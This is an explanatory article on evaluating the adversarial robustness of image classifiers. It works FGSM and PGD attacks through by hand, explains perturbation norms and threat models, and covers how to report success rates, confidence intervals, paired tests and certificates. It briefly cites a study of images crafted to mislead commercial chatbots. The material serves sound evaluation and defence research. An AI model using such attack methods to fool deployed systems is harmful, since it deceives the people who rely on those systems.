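# Measuring adversarial robustness: success rates, perturbation budgets, baselines and reporting

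## Adversarial examples and how attacks make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In a typical case, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and alters it by an amount most people could not see. The classifier then labels it as something else, often with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a model's capacity to keep giving the right answer under such changes. Researchers have been trying to measure it for more than a decade, with mixed results, and it is much harder than making a single adversarial example, which takes a few lines of code.

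### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Files usually hold whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and programs usually divide these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. Colour images have three numbers per pixel.

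A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how badly the model does on image x when the correct label is y. It is near zero when the model gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, to shift every weight so that the loss goes down.

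An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial notebook for the PyTorch software library, explains that the attacker leaves the weights unchanged, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and shifts the input to raise the loss.

Four pixels are enough to do this by hand. Take the image x = (0.40, 0.70, 0.60, 0.95), whose right label is "cat", and a very simple classifier that computes the score

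$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 + 0.5$$

and answers "cat" if z is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here z = 0.8 − 0.7 + 1.8 − 1.9 + 0.5 = 0.5. The usual conversion of a score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives "cat" 62%, so the classifier is right, though not by much.

### Where the idea comes from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image and wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in the valid range. Against AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they produced a set of ordinary-looking pictures, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or less than two of the 255 grey levels. Many of the adversarial examples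 also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

Computer security researchers reached nearly the same idea independently. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to break the file, so the attack was limited to adding them. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. The paper also demonstrates an attack on handwritten digits that got a "3" classified as a "7", with the total change capped at 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six per pixel.

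The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern that looks like static to a photograph of a panda made the classifier GoogLeNet label it a gibbon. The paper's explanation was that many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, the weights have average size m, and every pixel moves by ε in the direction that helps the attacker, the score moves by εmn. Moving the toy score by 0.8 takes a change of 0.1 in each of its four pixels. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, a change of about 0.0005 per pixel would be enough, which is far less than one grey level. This exaggerates the effect, because real weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs, but it shows why an attacker can succeed with very small changes to a large image.

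### The size of a change

Four norms are commonly used to define "slightly". A norm is a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. The table applies each norm to two changes to the toy image, one that alters every pixel and one that alters only the third.

| Norm | Size it records | Spread change (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10, +0.05) | One-pixel change (0, 0, −0.20, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
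| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length (root of the summed squares) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1 | total change | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 4 | 1 |

Both changes fool the classifier. The spread change takes the score to −0.2 and the one-pixel change takes it to −0.1. Which change is smaller depends on the norm used to measure them.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the change an attacker may make. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the spread change, while an ℓ0 budget of 1 permits only the one-pixel change. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only with its norm and pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for the panda, which was one step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004. How large ε should be is contested.

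### One step and many steps

The method behind the panda is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

The clipping sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that the result is still an image.

On the toy image with ε = 0.1 it goes as follows.

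1. The loss for the label "cat" is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.47 at z = 0.5.
2. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is −0.378 × (2, −1, 3, −2), or (−0.76, +0.38, −1.13, +0.76).
3. Only the signs matter: (−, +, −, +). Moving each pixel by 0.1 gives (0.30, 0.80, 0.50, 1.05).
4. No pixel can be brighter than 1, so clipping turns the last value into 1.00.
5. The new score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 1.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.2. The loss has risen to 0.80 and the classifier answers "dog".

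This is the spread change from the table. Clipping cost the attacker a little, since without it the score would have dropped to −0.3.

For a classifier as simple as this one (it is a logistic regression), Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact: no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget does more damage. In a deep network the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image, and a single long step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

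$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, projecting just means pulling back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, along with the usual clipping. With α = 0.04, the first toy pixel goes from 0.40 to 0.36, then 0.32, then 0.28, which is too far, so the projection puts it back at 0.30. PGD ends where FGSM did, because the signs of this gradient never change. In a deep network they do change, and the extra steps pay off.

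PGD usually starts at a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can rerun it from other points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is decent, but they noted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

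FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, in which the attacker sets ε and tries to cause an error within that budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. The "ostrich" search was a minimum-norm attack.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

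An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The formulas for the two differ only slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, gives both versions of FGSM. The untargeted version adds the step that raises the loss for the true label, and the targeted version subtracts the gradient sign for the label the attacker wants, which lowers the loss for that label.

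A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. An attacker without the weights can still try a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files and evaded the PDF detectors almost as often as with full knowledge. But transfer can fail badly. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped adversarial digits between six small models, the error rate on the receiving model ranged from 2% to 87%.

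An attacker's capability covers the perturbation budget and any other limits the setting imposes, such as the add-only rule for PDFs. It also covers when the attacker can act. The attacks here alter inputs to a trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes these as evasion attacks, and attacks that tamper with training as poisoning attacks.

### The worst case, and why attacks see only one side of it

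What an evaluator would like to know is how the model does when the attacker makes the best possible choice on every image. Mądry and colleagues write this as an expected worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Worst-case loss is the model's loss on each image under the most harmful permitted change δ, averaged over the data. Counting right and wrong answers instead of measuring the loss gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy is still an average over images, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure like 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

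For the toy image, the worst case can be calculated exactly. No ℓ∞ change smaller than about 0.067 can flip the answer, and any larger budget lets an attacker flip it. Real models rarely allow such a calculation, and there are too many possible images to check them all. For an 8-bit MNIST digit with ε = 8/255, each of the 784 pixels can take at least 9 values (a black pixel can only get brighter, by 0 to 8 grey levels), which makes more than 10^748 candidate images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, note that computing exact robust accuracy under these norms is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known general method stays fast as the problem grows. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random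 trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Evaluators run an attack and count how often it succeeds. If a model classifies 100 images correctly and PGD fools it on 40 of them, each of those 40 has an adversarial example that anyone can check. For the other 60, there may be no permitted change that fools the model, or PGD may have missed one because it took too few steps or because the model's gradients were useless to it (gradient masking). Robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 60%, and could be much lower. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on text classifiers, concludes that a successful attack is evidence by itself, while a failed one should be reported only with the search that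 produced it.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction. Most models have only the upper bound from attacks. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports both bounds for a small MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. PGD broke 10% of the images and the tightest proof method certified 88%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 88% and 90%. That gap is about as narrow as such gaps get, but the proofs took roughly 329 minutes per image, or 111 with the fastest of the paper's combined methods. A proof method that needs less computation, used alone, certified only 42% of images on the same network.

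Inkawhich's notebook is careful enough to run FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test images, where a shorter one might stop after the first misread digit. Accuracy falls from 99.12% with no attack to 87.43% at ε = 0.1 and 14.11% at ε = 0.3. The 87.43% figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, and the model may be less robust than it suggests, because Carlini and colleagues say FGSM was never meant as a strong test.

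## What one fooled image proves

TensorFlow, another widely used deep learning library, has a beginners' notebook much like Inkawhich's for PyTorch. Both use FGSM, and they differ mainly in how many images they attack.

TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* uses one photograph of a Labrador. The code computes the gradient sign once for MobileNetV2, a classifier trained on photographs, and adds it to the picture at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15 (on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, so these values do not compare directly with PyTorch's). It prints the model's top label and confidence above each result. The notebook has no test set, no comparison with random noise of the same size, and no threshold for success, so readers have to decide whether a wrong label at 20% confidence or a label for another breed of dog would count. It also states that the network becomes easier to fool as ε increases, which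 is usually true but can't be established from three altered copies of one photograph.

Inkawhich's code skips the 88 MNIST test digits that the model already gets wrong and attacks the other 9,912 at each of six budgets. It also shows the first five digits fooled at each budget, with the model's label before and after the attack.

| ε | Digits flipped, of 9,912 | Share | Labels in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
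| 0.05 | 307 | 3.1% | 2→8, 1→3, 3→5, 4→6, 4→9 |
| 0.10 | 1,169 | 11.8% | 9→4, 5→6, 9→5, 9→5, 3→2 |
| 0.15 | 2,804 | 28.3% | 3→5, 5→3, 1→6, 4→9, 7→9 |
| 0.20 | 5,053 | 51.0% | 7→2, 8→2, 4→8, 3→7, 5→3 |
| 0.25 | 7,194 | 72.6% | 8→3, 0→8, 6→5, 2→3, 1→8 |
| 0.30 | 8,501 | 85.8% | 1→9, 1→8, 5→8, 7→8, 0→2 |

The gallery doesn't show what share of digits the attack fools at each ε. Every row holds five wrong labels, and it would still do so if FGSM fooled only five digits in the whole test set. If anything, the pictures are misleading. Inkawhich notes that the changes start to show at ε = 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, so the most striking pictures, in which the digit looks untouched, come from ε = 0.05, where the attack fails 97% of the time. The gallery also doesn't show that, with the digits in random order, the code has to try about 160 on average to collect five successes at ε = 0.05, but only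 about six at ε = 0.3.

### Four claims

One fooled image can prove only that an adversarial example exists. People also use it to support other claims, such as that the model is fragile, that one attack is better than another, or that a defence works.

Proving that an adversarial example exists takes three checks: the model labels the original correctly, the change is within the budget, and the model labels the changed image wrongly. Attacks compute with real numbers, but image files store whole grey levels, so rounding can stop an example from fooling the model when the file is saved. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) therefore counts an attack as successful only after rounding every pixel to a whole level. Even a valid example may stop working after a tiny change to the image. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) showed a picture of a cat that a classifier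 labelled "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat".

Fragility is a claim about how often attacks succeed, and one success shows only that the rate is above zero. It can be slightly more informative if someone picks the image at random before running any attacks. Success rates in the PyTorch notebook range from 3.1% to 85.8%, and a success on a randomly chosen digit is 28 times as likely at the highest rate as at the lowest. One such success is therefore evidence against the model being robust, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 85%.

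A single image is even weaker evidence for comparing attacks. If attack A fools the model on an image where attack B failed, B missed an adversarial example that existed. But B may still do better on most other images, and A may have had a larger perturbation budget or more steps.

The claim that a defence works is the hardest of the four to support, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. One failed attack supports none of the four claims. It produces no adversarial example, and it doesn't rule one out either, since Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test for programs that prove robustness, includes inputs where an attack can fail even though an adversarial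 example exists. Its 26 networks give wrong answers at 206 planted points, and the networks were trained so that ordinary attacks would miss those points. Someone who ran PGD on one of these inputs, failed, and concluded that the input was safe would be wrong, and the test's answer key would show the planted point that the attack missed.

### Trying until something works

The factor of 28 assumes the digit was chosen before the attack was run. Suppose instead that someone keeps testing digits until an attack succeeds. At a success rate of 3.1%, 22 digits give an even chance of at least one success, and 100 digits give a 96% chance. At 85.8%, two digits are nearly always enough. Someone willing to test 100 digits will almost certainly find a fooled one in either case, so showing it provides almost no evidence about which kind of model it came from.

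The demonstrator has the same freedom in choosing the target label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports targeted FGSM on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with any ε allowed. The attack succeeded on 100% of images when the target was the easiest wrong label for each image, 42% when it was a random wrong label, and 0% when it was the hardest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 99%, 51% and 1%. An example of a 7 turned into a 9 is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows how the 9 was chosen.

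Leaving out failures can also reverse a trend. The same paper tried several formulas for the quantity that an attack should minimise. With one of them, the success rate fell from 80% for the easiest target labels to 44% for random ones and 18% for the hardest. The average ℓ2 change, calculated over successful attacks only, also fell, from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93, which made harder targets appear to need smaller changes. Most likely, the images that needed large changes had dropped out of the average.

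An attacker can also rerun PGD with new random seeds, or raise ε until the label flips. With no upper limit on ε, the attack should eventually succeed, so the only informative result is the ε at which it succeeded.

Evaluators should still search hard on every image, because a real attacker would try everything and a harder search brings the measurement closer to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. If attack A fools 30 of 100 images, attack B fools 25, and both fool the same 10, the evaluator should report 45 broken images out of 100. Extra seeds can count in the same way. This is legitimate because all 100 images stay in the denominator, and dropping the 55 that no attack broke would make the measurement meaningless.

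Readers usually can't detect this kind of selection. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of data sets for classifying time series, demonstrates this by making a vacuous idea look very good with results on twenty hand-picked data sets. It points out that an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results. Researchers therefore have to fix the selection in advance and report all of it. For example, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, includes every defence initially selected, whatever the outcome.

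### When one example is enough

One example can refute a claim that something never happens or that a protection always works. In 2017, Athalye was responding to an argument that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they see objects from many distances and angles. An adversarial picture of a cat seemed to support this, since the classifier labelled it correctly once it was enlarged by a factor of 1.002. Athalye then optimised the adversarial change against many randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted versions of the picture at once. The resulting image still fooled the classifier under new random transformations. That one image was enough to show that a change of viewpoint does not reliably protect a classifier, but it did not show how often the method works or whether it would work on a car.

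A certificate of robustness guarantees that no change within a stated radius of a particular input will alter the model's prediction, so one adversarial example inside that radius also refutes it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* contrasts certificates with empirical claims, such as a robust accuracy of 49.43% against PGD at ε = 8/255. One adversarial example can't refute that claim, because the figure already includes failures on about half of the test images. Refuting it would require a stronger attack that lowers accuracy on the same test set.

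Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its certificates hold only with a stated probability, 99.9% in Jung and Szyller's runs, so a single counterexample might be a failure that this probability allows.

The counterexample also has to fall within the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence certified as robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ change may still be useful, but it disproves the guarantee only if the change's ℓ2 size is also within the limit. An adversarial example made from an image that the certificate doesn't cover doesn't disprove the guarantee either.

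*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for robustness-proving programs whose rules apply this logic. If one program reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second has to produce a counterexample. The organisers run it through the network themselves, and a valid counterexample refutes the proof. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one false proof cancels out fifteen correct answers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove the property, another could find an example just outside the limits, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly.

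Tolerances this small matter because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, and that a search close to that radius turns up adversarial examples. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that itself came with a formal proof of correctness. It certifies an image if

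$$m > L\varepsilon$$

for every rival label, where m is the top label's lead over that rival and L bounds how fast the lead can change as the image changes. Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of three models, at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Any one of them would have been enough to show that the certificates are unsound for networks as computers actually run them.

How much this should worry a user depends on how many certificates are false and at what radius. At the radii people use for these models, such as 0.3 for MNIST, Murray's search refuted no certificates of test images. Murray then added a huge constant to every neuron in the MNIST model's last hidden layer and cancelled it at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered model still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier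 still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, and there may be more false ones because it was not exhaustive.

### The images an average hides

A high average can mislead in the other direction. At ε = 0.05, the PyTorch model still gets 96% of all digits right, but that doesn't help anyone who depends on the 307 that flip. To support their point that an average doesn't reveal such easily fooled images, Jung and Szyller designed an audit to find them. It uses canaries, a term from privacy research for records that an auditor plants in the training data to see what the model does with them.

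Their main example uses CIFAR-10 and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, in which the model learns from images that PGD has just altered.

1. The auditor trains a reference model on the normal data. For each training image, the auditor notes the runner-up, which is the wrong label with the highest score, and the margin m(x) by which the true label beats it.
2. The auditor estimates how small an attacker could make that margin:

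$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

3. The auditor takes the 500 images with the lowest s, which is 1% of the training set, and replaces their true labels with the runner-up labels. The pictures stay the same.
4. The auditor trains a new model on the altered data and checks which canaries it has learned, meaning that it gives them the planted label.
5. For each learned canary, the auditor runs 20 steps of PGD towards the true label, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and counts a recovery if the true label comes back.

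For the toy "cat" image at ε = 0.1, s is −0.3, the score FGSM would have reached without clipping. A negative value means the attacker can probably flip the label.

Jung and Szyller found that the new model had learned 67.40% of the canaries, or 337 of 500. PGD recovered 91.10% of these learned canaries within a budget of 8/255 and 61.13% within 4/255. The attack success rate at 8/255 was 36.82% on ordinary test images that the same model classified correctly. Nobody would have noticed this from the standard figures, since robust accuracy was 51.31% with canaries in the training data and 49.43% without. The 91.10% is the highest recovery rate they report for this defence across three training seeds, four canary ratios and eight ways of picking canaries. The others range from 75.59% to 88.99%, so the gap doesn't depend on a lucky run.

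Jung and Szyller take the gap as evidence of failures that average-case evaluation misses. That seems too strong, because the two rates count different events. An ordinary attack succeeds when it pushes a correctly classified image away from its true label. Recovery starts from an image that the auditor trained the model to misclassify and pushes it back towards the true label. What the model has learned from thousands of correctly labelled images of the same class helps the attack, so its usual success is not surprising. The recovery rate also leaves out the 163 canaries for which the model never learned the planted label.

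Several of the paper's checks support this reading. Jung and Szyller matched the canaries with 500 unaltered training images of the same classes and similar scores. The model gave only 23.80% of these the runner-up label, but PGD recovered 99.16% of the ones that got it, so a high recovery rate doesn't require a planted label. It doesn't require especially vulnerable images either. When they chose canaries at random and gave them runner-up labels, the model learned only 13.40% of them, yet PGD recovered 85.07% of those it learned. Recovery also fell from 65.60% when the training set held one copy of each canary to 35.88% when it held ten, and the latter is about the same as the ordinary attack success rate for that model. The recovery rate therefore seems to depend a lot on how strongly the model has learned the planted label. A more direct test of the easy-victims argument would attack correctly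 classified images with low scores away from their true labels and compare the success rate with 36.82%.

The results for certified defences are better evidence that an average can hide weak spots, because they include the same measurement for both groups. With randomised smoothing, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries. Some of that difference must come from the canaries' planted labels, which contradict what the model learns from similar images. PGD recovered no canary inside a positive certified radius, so the audit did not refute any of the certificates.

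## Measuring attack success over many images

An evaluation over many images rests on three counts. The evaluator runs the model on N test images, and it labels C of them correctly. The evaluator then attacks those C images within a budget ε, and the attack breaks S of them. The two standard measures are the attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{S}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C - S}{N}$$

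Clean accuracy is C/N, so the two are related by

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}\times\Big(1-\frac{S}{C}\Big) = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{ASR})$$

Inkawhich's MNIST counts at ε = 0.1 fit this: 0.9912 × (1 − 1,169/9,912) = 0.8743, which is the accuracy the notebook prints.

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack still counts against robust accuracy, because the worst-case definition allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged.

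### The choice of denominator

Papers use different denominators for attack success rate (ASR). *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) divides by the number of correctly classified images, as above. Cinà and colleagues divide by the number of images in the data set and count every wrong final label as a success, including labels that were wrong before the attack, so their ASR is 1 minus robust accuracy. Papers also define adversarial examples differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers accept any altered image whose label differs from the one the model gave the original. Under that definition, an attack that corrects the model's mistake would count as a success.

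The choice of denominator for the attack success rate can change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on models P and Q with the same 1,000 images.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Broken by the attack | 475 | 280 |
| ASR over correctly classified images | 50% | 40% |
| ASR over all images | 52.5% | 58% |
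| Robust accuracy | 47.5% | 42% |

Q looks more robust if only correctly classified images count, and P looks more robust if all images do. Both measures are legitimate. The 50% and 40% are the shares of correct answers that the attack turns wrong, while robust accuracy is how often a user gets a correct answer under attack. But the ASR over correctly classified images can be very misleading on its own. A model that labels every picture "cat" has an ASR of 0%, since no attack can change its answer, yet its robust accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common labels.

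Readers therefore need the clean accuracy to convert an ASR of this kind into robust accuracy. Shirian and colleagues give the counts needed for this conversion. They attacked several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ1 budget of 4 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. A model trained to resist ℓ1 changes had a clean accuracy of 87.06% and an ASR of 8.65%, so its robust accuracy was 79.5%. A model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes had a higher clean accuracy, 90.06%, but its ASR was 28.50%, so its robust accuracy was 64.4%.

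### How many images are enough

A success rate measured on a sample of images estimates the rate over all images of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated so that about 95% of samples would give a range containing the true rate.

| Successes | Images attacked | Measured ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
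| 47 | 50 | 94% | 84% to 98% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 49% to 51% |

The intervals for the two smallest samples are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. They contain every true success rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as extreme as the observed one or more extreme. After one success in one trial, the lower limit is 2.5%, because an attack with that true rate would fool a single image 2.5% of the time. After ten failures in a row, the upper limit is 31%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025. It would take about 370 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%.

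The other rows use the Wilson interval, where p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of images and z = 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works well for large samples. At a rate of 50%, it gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.0 with 10,000. It is unreliable for small samples and extreme rates. For 47 successes in 50, the interval's upper end is 100.6%, and for one success in one trial, the interval has zero width at 100%.

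A hundred images are enough to detect a large difference between attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests a method of altering images to mislead commercial chatbots, using 100 images per chatbot. Against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method's best version succeeded on 70% of images (Wilson interval 60.4% to 78.1%), and the stronger of two earlier attacks succeeded on 20% (13.3% to 28.9%). Against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same two attacks succeeded on 85% and 84%. The paper rightly advises caution about that one-point margin, because the interval for the 85% result runs from 76.7% to 90.7%.

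Researchers can also get an interval by resampling, which is useful for measures that have no simple formula. *StyleAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for face recognition, uses the bootstrap. It draws image pairs from the test set with replacement until it has as many as the set contains, then recalculates the accuracy. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. On a test set of 156 pairs, its defence did consistently better than the alternatives, but the intervals overlapped. At that size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 8 points.

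### What the interval leaves out

These intervals cover only the error from testing a limited number of images, not the error from using a weak attack, which can be much larger. Suppose an attack breaks 200 of 1,000 correctly classified images, but 800 of the 1,000 have an adversarial example within the budget. The Wilson interval runs from 17.6% to 22.6%. Testing more images will narrow it around 20%, which is the attack's success rate, even though about 80% of the images can be broken. The lower end is still useful because the share of breakable images is probably at least 17.6%. The upper end doesn't limit how many more images a better attack could break.

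Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how large this error can be. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and tried it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. A sampling margin of one point would not have revealed errors of that size.

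A formal-looking bound can hide the same problem. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, subtracts the exact upper limit on the ASR from 1 and calls the result a lower bound on the detector's "adversarial reliability". But the bound holds only for the attack used to measure that ASR.

The intervals also assume that the test images are a fair sample of the images that matter. A one-point margin of error on CIFAR-10 does not apply to photographs from a different source.

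### Comparing two attacks on the same images

If two attacks are run on the same images, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Suppose attacks A and B are both run on the same 1,000 correctly classified images.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 400 | 60 |
| A fails | 40 | 500 |

A has an ASR of 46% and B has 44%. Each has a margin of about 3 points, so the difference looks like noise, and a test that treats them as two unrelated samples gives z = 0.9. But the attacks behaved identically on 900 of the images, and those images can't show which attack is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 100:

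$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2.0$$

If the attacks were equally good, A alone would be as likely to succeed as B alone on each of those 100 images. A z of 2.0 corresponds to a 4.6% chance of a split at least this uneven, while the exact calculation for 100 coin tosses gives 5.7%, so the result is borderline at the usual 5% threshold. It is decent evidence that A is better, with a likely advantage of between almost nothing and 4 percentage points.

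The paired test was decisive in the ℓ1 study. Shirian and colleagues tested how much an ℓ1 attack depends on making large changes to a few pixel values. They ran APGD-L1, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on 700 ImageNet photographs with a total budget of 20. In one condition they also capped the change to any single value at 64/255. After five runs per image, the capped attack had broken 94.4% of the photographs and the uncapped attack 92.4%. The Wilson intervals, about 92.5% to 95.9% and 90.2% to 94.2%, overlap. Both attacks broke 643 images and neither broke 35. Only the capped attack broke another 18, and only the uncapped attack broke the other four. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.0043.

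The cap can't create new adversarial examples, since every change that respects it is also allowed without it. The significant result therefore shows that the uncapped search missed adversarial examples on at least 18 images. Adding those 18 to its total puts the uncapped ASR at 665 out of 700, or 95.0%, which is higher than either attack achieved. Shirian and colleagues also suspect that the search was too limited, and found that the gap between the capped and uncapped attacks shrank from 4 points after one run to 2 after five.

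Running many such tests makes false positives likely. With 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 46% even if all the attacks are equally good. *ARMOR++* makes 12 comparisons and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The 0.0043 from the ℓ1 study would have narrowly failed that test if it had been the smallest of 12. *ARMOR++* also reports differences in percentage points first, because relative gains look inflated when the baseline is low. For example, an attack that raises the ASR from 2% to 4% doubles it but succeeds on only two more images in a hundred.

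### Picking the images

The safest choice is the full test split, because the evaluator then can't choose which images to include. The images should not come from the training set, because models are usually more robust on images they were trained on. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures overfitting by subtracting robust accuracy on test images from robust accuracy on training images.

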